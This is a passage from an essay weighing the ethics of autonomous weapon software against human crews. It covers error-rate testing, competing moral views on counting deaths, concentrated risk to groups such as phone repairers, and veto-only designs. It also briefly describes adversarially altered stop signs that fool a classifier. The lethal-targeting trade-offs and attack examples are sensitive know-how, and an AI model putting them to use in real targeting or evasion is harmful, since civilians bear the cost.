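Comparing accuracy also requires many cases. If software makes no mistakes in 100 independent trials, its true error rate could still be about 3%. Testers would need more than 400 cases each for the crew and the software to have a good chance of detecting the difference between error rates of 5% and 10%. If most of the cases come from one road in one month, they provide much less evidence than the same number of independent cases.

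Even when the software performs well, people disagree about how well it must perform. Riesen, in an essay for the Blog of the APA, would accept the average performance of human-controlled systems. Arkin, like Simpson and Müller, asks for something better, so the same weapon could meet Riesen's standard but not theirs.

### Counting deaths, or refusing to count them

Suppose a good test exists and the software passes it. Over a year, crews would mistakenly kill 20 farm workers on the checkpoint road, while the software would kill 10 in the same number of strikes. Everything else is equal.

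If only the number of deaths matters, the army should use the software. But the count must include deaths from any extra strikes and the deaths of soldiers whose attackers the software failed to spot. Supporters of the weapons therefore cannot always rely on this view. By this standard, the second campaign in the table would be wrong if the extra strikes achieved nothing.

An absolute bar rules out the software however accurate it is, even if crews killed 20 farm workers and the software killed only one. The ICRC's *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026), a post on its law and policy blog, renews the organisation's call to ban autonomous weapons designed to target people. It cites Pope Leo XIV, who warned in May 2026 that handing decisions about force to machines undermines the basis on which any war could be justified. The post also argues that automated force will fall hardest on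 those least able to build or resist it. Unlike an absolute bar, this argument depends on harm, so evidence could in principle weaken it.

It is hard to see how an army could justify those 19 deaths to the families. The best reply is probably that the army has a third option of striking less often, so the crews' mistakes are a reason to restrain the crews rather than replace them. This reply is strong when nobody is in immediate danger but weak when attackers are about to reach the checkpoint.

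A threshold view lies between these two. It treats a human decision as valuable but allows a large enough saving of lives to outweigh it, as Purves, Jenkins and Strawser do. It is hard to say how large the saving must be. If software makes 1,000 strikes in the year and saves ten farm workers, each strike saves a hundredth of a life on average. Both figures describe the same ratio of 100 strikes without a human decision for each life saved, even though ten lives may seem enough to justify such killing and a hundredth of a life too little. The threshold therefore has to be set as a number of lives saved per strike, and people who hold this view rarely offer one.

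Zając also weighs these objections, but against the needs of national defence. He argues that governments such as those of Ukraine, Taiwan and South Korea protect their citizens' rights by being able to fight, so anyone who asks them to give up a major military advantage needs a powerful reason. His clearest example is an uncrewed fighter that attacks only enemy aircraft in airspace closed to civilian traffic. There are no civilians to misidentify there, and enemy aircrews can't surrender except by bailing out. This is a good argument against banning every autonomous weapon, but it gives much less support to the pickup software, because the danger to farm workers is part of what makes that weapon objectionable.

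### What civilians at risk would choose

Simpson and Müller would ask whether each person in danger could accept the policy. They compare the software to a dam above a valley that often floods. The dam creates a new danger for the villagers because it might collapse. But if they are less likely to drown with the dam than without it, they have reason to want it. Likewise, a civilian in a war should compare her risk from the software with her risk from an all-human force, since peace isn't one of the options.

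In the pickup case, that comparison depends on how many crews the army has. If it would otherwise send crews who make more mistakes than the software, she should welcome the software. If it has too few crews to watch her road and would otherwise leave it alone, she would face no risk from the army without the software, so any error rate makes her worse off.

Software that lowers the average risk to civilians can also raise the risk for one group. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that crews wrongly kill 100 of a town's 100,000 civilians, with the risk spread evenly. Software wrongly kills only 50, but 40 of them are among the 2,000 people who repair and resell phones, because they often handle phones that militants once used.

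| | Risk with crews | Risk with software |
|---|---|---|
| Phone repairers | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 50 |
| Everyone else | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 9,800 |

The software halves the number of deaths but exposes the repairers to 20 times the risk. They could object, just as the unlucky million could in Lenman's example. Crews have prejudices too, but different crews may make different mistakes, whereas all copies of a program tend to wrongly target the same people. Simpson and Müller's conditions should therefore apply to each identifiable group of civilians, not just to civilians as a whole.

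The philosophers Talbert and Wolfendale argue that accidental killings by the American military often reflect a relative disregard for civilians' safety. They want military judgements of "acceptable risk" to include a principle of the moral equality of non-combatants. One way to apply this principle would be to ask whether a government would bomb targets from the same list, with 35% civilians, if the insurgents were hiding in one of its own cities. If it would refuse, it needs a better justification than the software's accuracy for calling the risk acceptable abroad.

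### Who gains and who is wronged

So far, accuracy has mostly benefited civilians. But on the account that Skerker and colleagues defend, killing by machine wrongs combatants, because they have given only humans permission to target them. On this view, the four attackers have a complaint even though greater accuracy makes the farm workers safer.

Giving up human judgement for greater accuracy is harder to justify than an ordinary choice between two benefits. A patient may accept an impersonal surgeon who is more skilful because she benefits from the skill herself. A combatant targeted in a strike doesn't benefit from its accuracy in the same way. We don't usually think it is enough to tell someone we have wronged that other people are safer as a result.

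Existing law bans some weapons no matter how well they spare civilians. A poison gas that affected only combatants, for example, would still be illegal. Sparrow similarly objects to judging autonomous weapons only by the non-combatants they spare. He thinks some weapons are evil in themselves because using them fails to acknowledge the humanity of the people targeted. Skerker and colleagues answer that gas and napalm are cruel, while an autonomous weapon needn't cause more suffering than an ordinary missile.

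They seem right about the difference. If the attackers have a complaint, it is about who chose them as targets, and the crew could lawfully have killed them with the same missile. It is hard to believe that this complaint outweighs the lives of ten farm workers, who have done nothing to put themselves at risk. It might outweigh a very small gain in accuracy, or one that nobody has properly measured.

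Accuracy can also benefit combatants, because it is unlawful to attack them once they are wounded or trying to surrender. A weapon that recognised surrender better than frightened soldiers do would protect combatants who are giving up. But a weapon could be excellent at telling soldiers from farmers and still be unable to recognise surrender, so testers would have to measure the two abilities separately.

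### Software that can only stop a strike

An army often doesn't have to choose between accuracy and a human decision. If software is good at spotting children in a video, it can warn a crew about them without choosing anyone to kill. The two conflict mainly when there is no time for a person to decide or when jamming has cut the operator's link to the drone.

Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, propose software that can cancel an attack but never start one. They contrast it with Arkin's ethical governor, which would have to reason about everything the law permits, including proportionality. Their simpler version works like this:

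1. People select the target in the usual way and give it to the weapon.
2. On the way, the weapon's sensors look for a short list of things it mustn't hit, such as a Red Cross symbol, a protected site or a sign of surrender.
3. If it detects one that the planners didn't expect, it disobeys the order and follows a safe alternative.
4. It keeps a record, so that people can review what happened.

This design avoids most of the objections to killing by machine. A person has chosen everyone who dies, so the combatants Skerker and colleagues describe have no new complaint, and someone who believes in an absolute bar on killing by machine can accept it. The design could also help with self-steering drones like those both sides use in Ukraine. If the pilot loses her link to the drone after marking a truck, onboard software could still turn the drone away when it detects an ambulance.

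The enemy may try to exploit the veto by painting a red cross on an ammunition store. Galliott and Scholz answer that this is already a war crime and that armies could check suspicious sites with the Red Cross. Small marks on a real symbol could also stop software from recognising it. In one experiment they describe, researchers altered stop signs so that a classifier read every one as a speed limit sign. A second team found that a system which first had to locate the sign wasn't fooled. Galliott and Scholz think more research is needed, but they argue that a veto which sometimes fails is still better than none.

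They may be too optimistic about that, because the people in charge may become less careful. The first campaign in the table has 100 proposed strikes, a 10% error rate and a crew that catches half the errors. A veto that catches 30% of the remaining errors reduces wrongful strikes from 5 to 3.5. But if the crew starts to rely on the veto and catches only 20% of the errors, wrongful strikes rise to 5.6, which is worse than having no veto. This worry is plausible, since some of the staff who prepared the Minab strike had relied on a software check that apparently didn't exist. An army could reduce the danger by not telling crews which errors the veto can detect, though crews would probably work it out.

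French and Lindsay would leave even the veto to humans. They want software always to offer several options and to add neutral facts that people under stress might miss. They cite Haditha, Iraq, where US Marines killed 24 unarmed civilians in 2005 and failed to notice that a car was riding too high to be full of explosives. Software might have pointed out that the car wasn't carrying a heavy load. It could also remind troops of their rules of engagement. This approach leaves more room for judgement than a software veto does, but it works only if people listen and have a few seconds to think. In the last moments of a missile's flight, a software veto seems the better choice.

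Neither design would necessarily save the farm workers. Their truck has no protected symbol, and they aren't surrendering because they don't know anyone is about to attack them. A broader veto could cancel the strike whenever the software can't identify the long objects as weapons with high confidence. That would probably save some people carrying pipes, but it would also cancel some strikes on people carrying rifles, and soldiers at the checkpoint might die as a result. Someone would still have to decide how many of those failures to accept before knowing who was in the truck.
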